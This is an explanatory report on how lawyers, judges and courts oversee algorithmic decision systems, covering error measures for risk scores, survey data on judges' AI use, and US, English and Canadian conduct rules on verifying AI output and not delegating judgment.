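# How judges, lawyers and legal educators oversee the design, validation and monitoring of algorithmic decision systems

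## The systems, the people responsible and the basic terms

Courts and public agencies use software to calculate benefits, to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial and, more recently, to summarise files and draft orders. An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person's rights, duties, money or liberty. The deploying body is the court or agency that uses the system, and the supplier is the company or public unit that builds or sells it. A lawyer or judge may negotiate the contract, sit on the committee that approves the purchase, receive the system's output when deciding a case, or represent a person the decision goes against. They are trained in law, not statistics, so much of their oversight consists of questioning technical people and judging whether the answers are good enough.

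### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of system consists of fixed rules written in code. A typical example is a benefit calculator, for which an agency's programmers translate the statute into instructions (if the household's income is below the limit, pay the standard amount less a set fraction of earnings). The same facts always produce the same payment. Courts have calculators too. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public catalogue of court technology, and its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) mentions tools that calculate scales for sentencing and compensation, a task well suited to fixed rules. When such a system goes wrong, usually either the data are wrong or the code doesn't match the statute, for example because a programmer left out an exception or nobody updated the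 code after an amendment. A lawyer who can obtain the coded rule can check for a mismatch by comparing it with the statute.

Developers derive a statistical risk score from past cases rather than from a statute. To build one for bail hearings, a developer takes the records of people whom courts released and notes who missed a hearing. A computer then finds the weights for facts such as age and earlier missed hearings that best separate the people who missed a hearing from those who didn't. For a new defendant, the system combines the weights into a score that reflects how often people with similar records missed a hearing. Parole boards can use scores built in the same way to estimate the risk of reoffending after release. Some of these scores are short checklists with published points, which look like fixed rules, but the points still come from data, so a lawyer can tell whether they work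 only from a test on real outcomes. CEPEJ's *Model Technology Curriculum for Judges* (2026) proposes advanced training that includes the distinction between rule-based and machine-learning systems among its first topics.

Language models are AI systems that generate text. *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (Bloomberg Law, March 2026) describes US federal judges exploring their use for drafting jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. One magistrate judge in Florida had used such a tool during a hearing to research a point that came up. The characteristic error of language models is making things up. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of federal judges, includes two examples. One judge said a law clerk had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched, and ten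 of the eleven cases in it did not exist. Another judge had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. These are anecdotes, and the first judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, but they show the kind of error readers have to look for.

A product can belong to more than one type. For example, a Bulgarian tool listed in CEPEJ's catalogue under the prediction of litigation outcomes detects patterns in past judgments and also generates draft judicial acts.

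### Deciding and advising

A system decides when its output takes effect without further human action, as when a benefit calculator sets next month's payment overnight. It advises when a person has to adopt the output first, as with a bail score given to a judge. On paper, almost all court systems are advisory, and CEPEJ has received no reports of fully automated decision-making without any human supervision. That statement covers justice systems, not benefit agencies, and depends on what national authorities choose to report. Supervision can also mean anything from a judge working through the file afresh to an official with two hundred cases to clear pressing "confirm".

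The second official blurs the line because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias. An override, meaning a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, takes time and may require written reasons, and the person who makes it will have to answer for it if things turn out badly. If staff almost never override the system, it may in fact be making the decisions, whatever the policy calls it. A low override rate doesn't prove this, since a very accurate system would also have one. To tell the difference, someone has to look at how staff handle the cases the system got wrong.

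Software can also have a large effect on a case before anyone decides it. CEPEJ's catalogue includes tools that rank tasks or people by priority, and others that summarise documents. A low ranking disadvantages an applicant with an urgent request, even though it is not a judgment, and a judge who relies on a summary may never see a fact the software left out. Judges do not always separate using AI to inform a decision from using it to make one. The federal survey listed "inform decisions" and "make decisions" as separate uses of AI, and judges selected the second more often for themselves than for their staff. Jaitley and colleagues do not report what sort of decisions the judges had in mind.

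### From design to retirement

The CEPEJ curriculum briefly describes the life of an AI system: people collect and select data, train the system, validate it and put it to use. A body that deploys the system must also approve it, monitor it and eventually switch it off.

Design begins with the deploying body stating what problem it wants to solve, though many apparently skip this step. CEPEJ criticises the development of judicial AI tools for often pursuing technology for its own sake, so that existing tools do not always meet a real need. The government lawyer should be involved at this stage, to ask what legal authority the agency has for the decision and to secure access to test results and records in the contract. The supplier's lawyer represents a client that will want to protect its trade secrets and limit its liability.

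Validation tests, before a system is used, whether it does its stated task well enough on the people and cases it will be applied to. Technical staff or outside evaluators run the tests, but what counts as a correct answer, and which mistakes are least acceptable under the law, are questions for the government lawyer and, in a court, for judges. A system can predict accurately and still have no lawful basis. Validation is narrower than an algorithmic impact assessment, which UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) define as an examination, before deployment, of a system's risks and future effects on society. The same guidelines define an algorithmic audit as a check, after deployment, of compliance with regulations or of a narrower matter such as bias or security.

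A court committee or the head of an agency usually decides whether to approve a tool. CEPEJ's curriculum proposes that judges who have completed advanced training serve on expert panels that institutions can consult about a tool's suitability. New York's courts have an advisory committee of judges, court administrators, practising attorneys and academics, who fit the work around their regular duties, while a separate technology division approves individual products. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York rules by a member of the state's appellate court staff, points out that this approval marks a product as technologically safe, not as suitable for any particular task. For example, a judge can't tell from the approved list whether a summarising tool summarises affidavits correctly.

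Once the system is in use, the judge or agency official receives its output in individual cases, and counsel for the person affected can contest that output if someone has disclosed that a system was used. The deploying body, usually through its committee or the head of the court, is responsible for monitoring, which is the continuous measurement of a system's errors and effects while it is in use. Counsel who act for many affected people may notice a pattern before the deploying body does. CEPEJ reports that countries have not yet set up systematic ways to collect and analyse data on how AI applications affect their justice systems, so an overseer should expect to find the least information at this stage.

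Monitoring is needed because of drift, a change in a system's accuracy over time when its inputs, its setting or the model itself has changed. If a court starts sending text-message reminders and fewer defendants miss hearings, a bail score built on older records will overstate everyone's risk, even though the software is the same. The remedy is revalidation, which repeats the original test after time has passed or after the system, the law or the population has changed. If the system fails, the deploying body retires it, and the government lawyer must make sure the records are kept and advise whether past decisions need reopening. Counsel for the people affected will press to have the records kept and the decisions reopened.

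Law teachers prepare everyone else involved but are not responsible for a particular stage themselves. For judges, CEPEJ wants the teaching shared between colleagues with experience of new technology and computer scientists who understand how courts work.

### Measuring error

Arguments about these systems often go wrong because people use the same percentage to mean different things. In a hypothetical example, a court releases 100 defendants before trial, and a risk score flags 30 of them as likely to miss a hearing. The court takes no action on the flags, and its records later show who attended.

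| | Missed a hearing | Attended every hearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags, here 16 of the 80 who attended, or 20 percent. The remaining 80 percent is the specificity. The system failed to flag 6 of the 20 people who missed a hearing, a false negative rate of 30 percent. It flagged the other 14, which gives a recall (or sensitivity) of 70 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome, here 14 of 30, or 47 percent. Lawyers who have used software to sort documents for disclosure will know this measure as precision.

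In the table, a flagged defendant is slightly more likely than not to attend every hearing. The false positive rate of 20 percent can be misread as meaning that this defendant has an 80 percent chance of missing one. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the system is right about 78 people out of 100, while one that flagged nobody would be right about 80.

Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, the share of the whole group that has the outcome. If the same system is used in a town where only 10 defendants in 100 miss a hearing, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same, it flags 7 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. Only 7 of its 25 flags, or 28 percent, are then correct. A supplier's figures from one jurisdiction therefore cannot replace a test in another.

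Most systems score people on a scale, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a person is flagged. A lower cut-off correctly flags more of the people who will miss a hearing, but it also wrongly flags more of those who will attend. Choosing the cut-off means weighing one kind of harm against another, and it should not be left to the supplier's engineers. Two other measures describe the scale as a whole. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people assigned a 30 percent risk go on to have the outcome. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. A court cannot work out from a high AUC how many people the system will wrongly flag at the cut-off the court has chosen.

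All these figures depend on the right-hand columns of the table being true. The reference standard is the answer treated as correct when a system's output is marked. Here it is the court's attendance record, which counts a defendant who was in hospital as having missed court. If the court had detained the 30 people flagged, there would be no record of whether they would have come back, and nobody could fill in the top row.

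Language models fit this scheme badly. When software sorts a fixed set of documents, one can count what it found and missed, but a draft judgment is a single piece of writing with no such total to count against. Williams divides its possible faults into errors of commission, such as an invented citation, and errors of omission, such as a missing controlling precedent. A reader can check the first kind against the source but can find the second only by redoing the research. Statistical methods can still be applied to generated documents, although Williams claims otherwise. One can run a tool on a few hundred test questions and count the wrong answers, as studies cited by Williams did for legal research tools. Such a count does not show whether a particular draft is sound, how serious the errors are or how likely a reader is to catch them. On those last two points, Williams finds almost no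 evidence for legal work.

### How many use these tools, and how few have training

The most quoted figures, from UNESCO, are also the weakest. UNESCO reports that 44 percent of the judicial operators it surveyed already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that 563 people from 96 countries answered, about six per country. In late 2023, UNESCO approached its own network, which includes prosecutors, lawyers and researchers as well as judges. Half of those who had used AI at work had done so only monthly or once. UNDP's *Asia-Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action* gives the 9 percent as the share of operators who have themselves received training or guidance, but UNESCO's figure is the share who said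 their organisation had provided it.

The survey of US federal judges is more reliable. Jaitley and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 of them responded between 2 and 19 December 2025. One of the researchers says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, this is the first such study to use a random sample. Just over 60 percent of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. When asked about training from court administration, 45.5 percent said there had been none and 15.7 percent were not sure. About three in four of the judges who were offered training attended, so lack of interest does not explain why so many reported having none.

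The margin of error, about 9 percentage points, accounts only for chance in sampling, not for the possibility that the 390 judges who did not reply differ from those who did. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to say anything about appeals courts. Half to three-fifths is a safer estimate of the share of judges who use AI than the headline "more than 60 percent", because the answers varied with the question. When asked about a list of named tools, 38.4 percent of judges said that they never used any of them, but when asked about tasks, 51 percent ticked "I don't use AI in my work". The survey did not define AI, and some judges may not count the AI features in their usual research database.

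CEPEJ counts systems, not people. Its catalogue held 125 tools in February 2025, according to CEPEJ's *1st Report on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the judiciary* (2025), and the second report, adopted in June 2026, counts 176. According to a copy in the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), the catalogue listed 70 systems under decision support and 4 under the prediction of outcomes on 19 February 2026, though a system can appear in two categories. Many of the 176 are still pilots, although CEPEJ's curriculum describes them all as "currently in use". The catalogue's description, CEPEJ's *Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI*, says that some entries are not AI, that tools made for law firms are left out and that the list may be incomplete. The total also doesn't show how many decisions the systems affect, since a pilot in one courthouse counts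 the same as a national system.

### Where a duty to oversee comes from

A lawyer's or judge's duty to oversee an algorithmic decision system comes from a combination of professional-responsibility rules (the binding conduct rules for lawyers and judges, enforced by discipline), public law and the policies of individual courts, not from a single rule. In New York, for example, Williams describes a comment to the lawyers' competence rule that covers the technology they use, a court rule in force since 1 June 2026 that offers judges an optional model rule on AI in filings, and a separate policy that governs judges and court employees. In the European Union, the AI Act classes systems that assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law as high-risk. According to CEPEJ, the duties attached to high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

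The instructions in the New York instruments all apply to the person using the tool, who should understand it, verify its output and review a document before filing it. They offer little guidance to a government lawyer negotiating the purchase of a risk score, who has to work from the general duty of competence, the agency's obligations under public law and any policy the agency has written for itself.

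## What professional rules require of lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association and cannot discipline anyone. Its Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind a lawyer only in the version her state has adopted. Most states follow the Model Rules closely, so they are the best single guide to what American lawyers owe their clients and the courts. Each rule has comments that explain it but add no obligations. The ABA's ethics committee also publishes formal opinions on how the rules apply to new situations. These opinions are persuasive but not binding, as JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes, so state bars and courts may disagree with them.

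Resolutions carry even less weight. In Resolution 604, adopted in February 2023, the ABA's House of Delegates urged developers to keep AI systems under human control and to document their main design and data decisions. It also urged that organisations be accountable for any legally recognised harm their use of AI causes, unless they took reasonable steps to prevent it. The delegates were addressing legislatures and the organisations that build and use AI, and no bar can discipline a lawyer because her client ignores the resolution. A government lawyer can still borrow from it when drafting a contract, for example by requiring the supplier to keep design records.

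### A lawyer who uses a tool herself

The rules apply most directly to a litigator who uses a language model for her own research and drafting. Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the work. Under comment 8, that includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 1.4 requires her to consult the client about the means she uses and to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. Rule 1.6 protects all information about the representation, so pasting a client's file into a chatbot may breach the rule. Rule 3.3 forbids her to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court and requires her to correct any she has already made.

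Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require a lawyer who manages a firm or supervises others to make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff also comply with the professional rules. The comments to Rule 5.3 extend this duty to outside services that help with client work, such as a document-processing company. The lawyer must therefore look into how an AI supplier handles her client's files.

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not be experts, and they must check its output to an appropriate degree before relying on it. They need the client's informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. They must also tell the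 client about their use of AI if the client asks, or if the output will influence an important decision, such as whether a case is worth pursuing.

The committee left open how much checking is enough, because that depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, which resembles validation, a lawyer who wants software to summarise a large set of contracts can first read a smaller number herself and compare them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the rest. The committee set no sample size or acceptable error rate, and people trust small samples more than they should. A lawyer who finds no errors in 20 randomly chosen summaries still cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that 13 percent of all the summaries are wrong. The opinion covers only generative AI in a lawyer's own practice, so it does not directly help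 someone advising an agency on a bail score.

### New rules in California and New York

Rule changes since 2025 have focused on the same kind of lawyer, largely because of invented citations. When California's legislature took up the problem, a committee analysis cited a researcher's catalogue of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI hallucinations, according to Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026). The governor signed the resulting statute, Senate Bill 574, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

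Under the statute, attorneys may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. They may not enter confidential or personally identifying information into a system unless access is limited to themselves and authorised people who also owe confidentiality. They must tell the court about any use of generative AI for the documents they submit.

WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) describes two duties of accuracy. An attorney who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors in any material she uses. The attorney responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, whether or not AI supplied the citation. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) interprets this to mean that she cannot rely solely on somebody else's check. Mondaq's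 *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026) explains that courts can sanction attorneys and their firms for unverified citations, but the other side cannot file a sanctions motion if the attorney withdraws or corrects the filing within 21 days of being served with the motion.

The legislature did not define "delegate". An attorney who asks a tool for a first draft and reworks it has presumably not delegated anything, but one who signs whatever the tool produces may well have, even if the firm's records show that a human reviewed it. Courts will have to decide the cases in between.

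The State Bar of California's own rule changes are moving more slowly. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the conduct rules and to consider agentic tools, which can carry out a series of tasks without a prompt for each. The bar's trustees approved updated guidance in May 2026. According to the bar's *Agenda Item 6.3* (2026), the update clarifies how existing duties apply to such tools.

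California's rule amendments on AI are still proposals. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reports the March draft's verification requirement, which the drafting committee narrowed after public comment. Under the June version, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer would have to exercise professional judgment about every aspect of her use of technology, including inputs and outputs, but the express duty to verify applies to cited authorities. Another proposed comment treats exposing client information to an AI tool as "revealing" it if this creates a substantial risk that someone will use the information in a way inconsistent with the duty of confidentiality. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to set internal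 policies on AI. The second comment period closed on 6 August 2026.

Enforcement doesn't depend on any of these changes. In *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), attorneys before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, filed briefs citing nonexistent cases, then denied using AI and called the errors typographical. WilmerHale reports that the court sanctioned them for breaching duties that apply however a lawyer prepares a filing, not for using AI. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that a California State Bar judge declined to send a lawyer accused of filing AI-drafted nonexistent citations to an alternative discipline programme.

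The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which its delegates approved on 31 October 2026, include a separate guideline on "Bias, Reliability, and Consequential Uses". Its heading comes closer to the problems of risk scores than anything in the California statute does. The association is a voluntary body, so its guidelines are advisory.

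### A lawyer who advises an agency

Suppose a benefits agency is building a calculator, and its lawyer finds that the programmers have left out the statute's hardship exception. The California duties to verify output and citations do not apply, because the calculator is not generative AI and she is not using it to practise law, so she has to rely on older rules.

To be competent under Rule 1.1, a lawyer must look into the facts of a problem as well as the law. If an agency asks its lawyer whether an automated calculator is lawful, she needs to know what the code does, with a programmer's help if necessary. Rule 1.4 requires her to explain the matter well enough for the agency to make an informed decision, and forwarding a supplier's accuracy report is rarely enough. If most of the people a fraud-detection score flags have done nothing wrong, she needs to tell the head of the agency that,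 and explain what the law requires the agency to do before stopping their payments.

Rule 2.1 requires an agency's lawyer to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice, even when the agency would rather not hear it. She may raise moral and social considerations as well as legal ones. She can ordinarily wait until the agency asks for advice, but Rule 1.4 may require her to offer it unasked if she knows that the agency's plan is likely to have serious adverse legal consequences for the agency.

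If the programme director decides to launch the calculator anyway, Rule 1.13 applies. The lawyer's client is the agency, not the director. If she knows that an official is breaking or intends to break the law in a way that could be attributed to the agency and is likely to cause it substantial injury, she must act in the agency's best interest. That normally means taking the matter to a higher authority, and to the highest if the problem is serious enough. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated debt calculation went ahead although government lawyers had warned that it was unlawful.

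The duty to report up applies only when the lawyer knows of a violation. Suspecting that the software is inaccurate is not enough, and neither is knowing that the system is harsh, because a harsh system can be legal. Rule 5.3 does not make the lawyer responsible for the supplier's engineers, because they are working for the agency rather than helping her provide legal services.

### A lawyer employed by the supplier

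The supplier's in-house lawyer owes her duties to the company. Suppose she is preparing a bid to sell a bail score and learns that internal tests found a false positive rate twice as high as the one in the bid. Rules 1.2 and 4.1 prohibit her from helping the company commit fraud and from making a false statement of material fact to the buyer. Rule 2.1 requires her to tell the managers plainly what they risk. If they submit the false figure anyway, Rule 1.13 requires her to refer the matter to more senior people in the company, provided the rule's other conditions are met. A fraudulent public contract could easily meet them.

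It is much harder for the company's lawyer to warn the court that is about to buy the score, because Rule 1.6 protects what she learned while representing the company. The exceptions allow disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, or substantial financial injury from a fraud in which the client has used the lawyer's services. The false bid might fit the second exception, since the court would be paying for something it did not get. A defendant's loss of liberty fits neither exception. Massachusetts has added an exception to prevent wrongful incarceration, but it is doubtful whether that covers pretrial detention based partly on a faulty score. Rule 1.13 also permits disclosure outside the organisation if its highest authority fails to deal with a clear violation, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organisation, not to the people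 scored.

If the company appears in court, Rule 3.3 requires its lawyer to correct any false statement of material fact she has made to the court, even if doing so reveals confidential information. If the company offers evidence through her and she later learns it is false, she must take reasonable remedial measures, including disclosure if necessary.

### A lawyer for a person affected

Competence for a defence or benefits lawyer starts with noticing that an algorithmic system was involved in a decision. A lawyer who treats a risk score like a probation officer's opinion won't ask which cut-off the court chose or who tested it. Rule 1.1 allows her to learn an unfamiliar field or bring in someone who knows it. If she hires a statistician, Rule 5.3 requires her to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the statistician protects the client's confidences.

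Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to discuss with clients whether challenging the system is worth it. An expert may cost more than the benefit in dispute, and a defendant in custody may prefer a quick hearing to a long argument about disclosure. The client decides whether to settle, even if the settlement leaves the system in use for everyone else. Rule 2.1 requires candid advice, which includes telling the client when the score probably made no difference to the outcome.

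Rule 3.3 limits how both sides use statistics. A prosecutor who knows what a false positive rate is may not tell the judge that the rate shows how likely this defendant is to miss a hearing. Defence counsel may not present another city's error rate as the local court's. The rule applies only to statements a lawyer knows to be false, so honest confusion falls under the duty of competence instead.

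### England and Canada

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code requires solicitors in England and Wales to provide a competent service and keep their knowledge up to date, without singling out technology. Solicitors remain accountable for the work of people they supervise, and they may not mislead the court or be complicit when a client does. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the Divisional Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The judges also expected the leaders of firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked.

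The larger difference from the Model Rules is that, when the English regulator's principles conflict, those that protect the wider public interest, such as upholding the proper administration of justice, take precedence over the client's interests. This matters most to lawyers who defend an institution's software in court, as the Post Office's lawyers did while it prosecuted branch managers on evidence from a faulty accounting system. The rule resolves conflicts between principles but does not require solicitors to look for faults in the software.

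Canada's law societies, which regulate lawyers province by province, share a Model Code whose commentary resembles comment 8. A lawyer who knows that her organisation is acting illegally in a matter she is handling must advise it to stop, going to the board if necessary. This duty is stricter than the American one because it applies whether or not the organisation is likely to suffer. If the organisation persists, she must withdraw from the matter. Unlike Rule 1.13, the Canadian rule does not itself permit her to tell outsiders, so an agency could lose its lawyer over an unlawful system without the public learning why.

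### Whether a lawyer must audit a client's system

Some writing in this field suggests that lawyers have a duty to audit a client's system for error and bias, or have it audited. Shope (2021) comes closest to making a full case for this duty, in *Lawyer and Judicial Competency in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. He reasons that lawyers and judges must be competent in the technology they use, that they cannot understand an AI tool if its supplier conceals how it works, and that no standard way of documenting such tools exists. He therefore proposes that every AI tool that a lawyer or judge uses, or that anyone uses in court proceedings, come with a form for the dataset and another for the model. Lawyers and judges would file the forms or keep them available for audit. If someone uses the dataset form in court, a representative would sign it under penalty of perjury.

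Shope adapted the questions on the dataset form from *Datasheets for Datasets*, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The dataset's creators must explain how they checked that a sample represents the wider population, and list tasks for which nobody should use the data. If the data concern imprisonment, they must disclose any company in the ownership chain with an interest in the prison industry. The form also reveals when one measure is used as a proxy for another. Some developers of reoffending scores, for example, have used arrests as a proxy for crimes, which overstates the risk for people from heavily policed neighbourhoods.

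Shope's argument overstates what the conduct rules already require. Rule 1.1 requires what is reasonably necessary, and a lawyer can sometimes learn more about a tool by testing it on her own documents than by reading the supplier's description. Shope accepts that competence does not always require expertise and can consist of knowing one's limits and seeking help. A lawyer also cannot force a supplier to complete a form, though she can refuse to use the tool. If the tool is a general language model trained on much of the public web, nobody could usefully answer a question about how each person in the data consented. The forms work better as a list of what to demand in a contract than as a test of whether a lawyer is competent.

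Even if Shope were right about the tools lawyers use, it wouldn't follow that lawyers must audit the systems their clients build. The conduct rules govern a lawyer's own work, and they apply to a client's system only through the advice she gives, the people she supervises and what she tells a court. The comments to Rule 2.1 nearly settle the question, since they state that a lawyer ordinarily has no duty to initiate an investigation of a client's affairs. Resolution 604 doesn't create such a duty either, because it makes organisations accountable for harm but doesn't call on their lawyers to look for it.

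It would be a stretch to read Rule 1.16 as requiring lawyers to measure a benefit system's error rate, although the rule offers the best argument for such a duty. Since the ABA amended it in August 2023, the rule has required a lawyer to inquire into the facts of each representation to decide whether she may accept or continue it. The ABA made the change largely out of concern about money laundering, and its main target is clients who want a lawyer's help with crime or fraud.

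Lawyers have a limited duty to investigate an algorithmic system, and its extent depends on what they have agreed to do. A lawyer hired to negotiate a supplier's payment terms need not examine its training data, but one asked whether a score discriminates unlawfully needs error rates for the groups concerned to answer competently. If the agency has none, she should advise it to commission a test or make clear that her opinion rests on untested assumptions. She may also need to investigate before making a claim to a judge. Under the comments to Rule 3.3, a lawyer who asserts something as a matter of her own knowledge must know it to be true or believe it after reasonably diligent inquiry, so a lawyer who has read only the supplier's brochure risks breaching the rule if she asserts that the system is accurate. Refusing to open the test report does not let her disclaim knowledge, because a disciplinary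 body can infer what she knew from the circumstances.

### Tools designed for the profession

Conduct rules largely regulate the person using a tool rather than the tool's design. Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, argues that the design is also an ethical matter. She is responding to Richard and Daniel Susskind, who treat lawyers mainly as a source of expertise in *The Future of the Professions* and conclude that people need reliable outcomes and should get them from a machine if it can provide them. Delacroix thinks this overlooks what is special about needing a lawyer. A person accused of murder, or one who has suddenly fallen into poverty, can lose the ability to shape how others see them, and a careless professional can make this worse. She believes that moral equality is at stake in the relationship between lawyer and client, and that the default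 should therefore be systems that help lawyers meet their responsibility, with full automation kept for matters such as parking fines.

She concludes that an app that tells dismissed workers about their severance pay should also refer them to an employment lawyer and perhaps to other support. She also thinks tools for lawyers should widen their view of a case, for instance by raising the interests of a client's relative whom nobody has mentioned. The tools should require regular input from their users, so that the profession keeps correcting the system and stays in the habit of making judgments.

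The evidence for this last idea is indirect. Delacroix cites a simulated flight task in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one when the aid missed something. She suspects that lawyers will be even more tempted to defer, because legal problems involve value judgments that people are glad to hand over. That is plausible, but using flight instruments is very different from doing legal research, and she acknowledges that such experiments may not capture how people behave at work. She does not test a legal tool built on her principles. Lawyers might also start answering constant requests for input without thinking about them.

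No conduct rule requires a lawyer to buy or build tools of this kind. But Rule 2.1 allows the agency's lawyer to raise Delacroix's concern before the system is built. For example, the lawyer could ask whether officials should have to record their own view of a case before they see the score.

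## What rules require of judges and courts

Judges in the United States follow different conduct rules from lawyers. The ABA's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, like its Model Rules for lawyers, is binding only in states that adopt it. State commissions investigate complaints, and a judge who breaks the rules can face anything from a private warning to removal. Federal judges have their own code. The ABA last rewrote the Model Code in 2007, and none of its rules mentions AI, so a judge who receives a risk score or a machine-written draft has to apply the code's general duties.

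### The individual judge

The ABA's Rule 2.5 requires judges to perform their judicial and administrative duties competently and diligently, and its comment describes competence in much the same words as the lawyers' rule. The Maine Code of Judicial Conduct's *Rule 2.5* (2015) is identical to the ABA's rule. The comment to the Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct's *Rule 2.5* extends competence to the benefits and risks of technology relevant to a judge's work.

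Even without Indiana's addition, a judge who uses a bail score needs to know what outcome it predicts and how often its flags are right. In the hypothetical court described earlier, more than half of the flagged defendants attended every hearing, so a judge who treats a flag as a finding that the defendant will abscond has misunderstood the evidence. The rule also covers "administrative" duties, so a judge on a purchasing committee owes the same competence there as on the bench.

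Rule 2.7 requires a judge to hear and decide the cases assigned to her unless she is disqualified. The American Bar Association's (ABA) main concern was judges who step aside to avoid difficult or unpopular cases, so the rule only indirectly supports a ban on delegating decisions to software. Rule 2.9, on private communications, supports it better. In the text published by the ABA, a judge may consult court staff and other judges as long as she does not "abrogate the responsibility personally to decide the matter". She therefore may not hand the decision to a law clerk, and presumably may not hand it to a program either.

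A judge who detains everyone the score flags and releases everyone else has let whoever chose the cut-off decide her cases. If another judge reads the file, considers the defendant's job and family, and reaches the same result, she has decided the case herself. The two orders may look the same, but only the second judge could give reasons that refer to this defendant.

Rule 2.9(C) forbids a judge to investigate the facts of a case independently. She may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to judicial notice, meaning those too well established to need proof. In 2007 the ABA moved this ban from the commentary into the rule and added a comment extending it to electronic information (American Judicature Society, 2012). The ban does not cover legal research, so a judge may ask a language model which cases deal with late notice. But if a defendant says he missed court because no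 bus was running, she may not ask the model for the timetable. A judge can also consider a fact outside the record without looking for one, if she relies on a machine-written summary that includes testimony no witness gave.

A risk score is also information about the defendant. If a pretrial office sends it only to the judge, the parties cannot point out that it was calculated from the wrong age or someone else's conviction. The rule lets judges consult staff only if they make reasonable efforts to avoid receiving factual information outside the record. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the safest course is to give both sides the score and the facts used to calculate it.

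A judge who wants to understand the statistics behind a score can take a general course or ask the parties for evidence. She cannot call a statistician about the case, because the exception for outside experts covers only written advice on the law, with notice to the parties. Williams mentions a judge who improvised reliability experiments on AI while deciding a dispute. This is understandable, but any results that influence the decision are evidence that neither side presented, and both sides should at least have a chance to respond.

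Under Rule 2.12, a judge must require staff and others under her direction and control to act consistently with her own obligations. She is therefore responsible for a clerk who drafts with a chatbot, and she needs to know that the clerk does so. The chief justice of New South Wales, Australia, has told judges there to require their associates and researchers to disclose when they use generative AI, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. Rule 2.12 does not extend to the supplier of a risk score, because the judge does not direct the supplier's engineers. The rule also requires judges who supervise other judges to take reasonable measures to ensure that those judges do their work properly, so a presiding judge who learns that a colleague signs whatever a tool produces must act.

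### Drafting and judgment in New York

New York has applied these general duties to AI in a policy that binds every judge and court employee. The interim policy, published with the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), covers court work on any device, including a judge's own laptop. Judges may not delegate decision-making to "any other person or entity", and they must ensure that AI tools never take part in decisions they are ethically obliged to make themselves. The policy bases these requirements on state conduct rules that require judges to promote confidence in the judiciary and to dispose of cases promptly, efficiently and fairly.

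In January 2026, the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) issued its first annual report, with an appendix on the ethics of AI use by judges and their staff. According to Williams's summary of the committee's position, a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should validate the output independently before relying on it.

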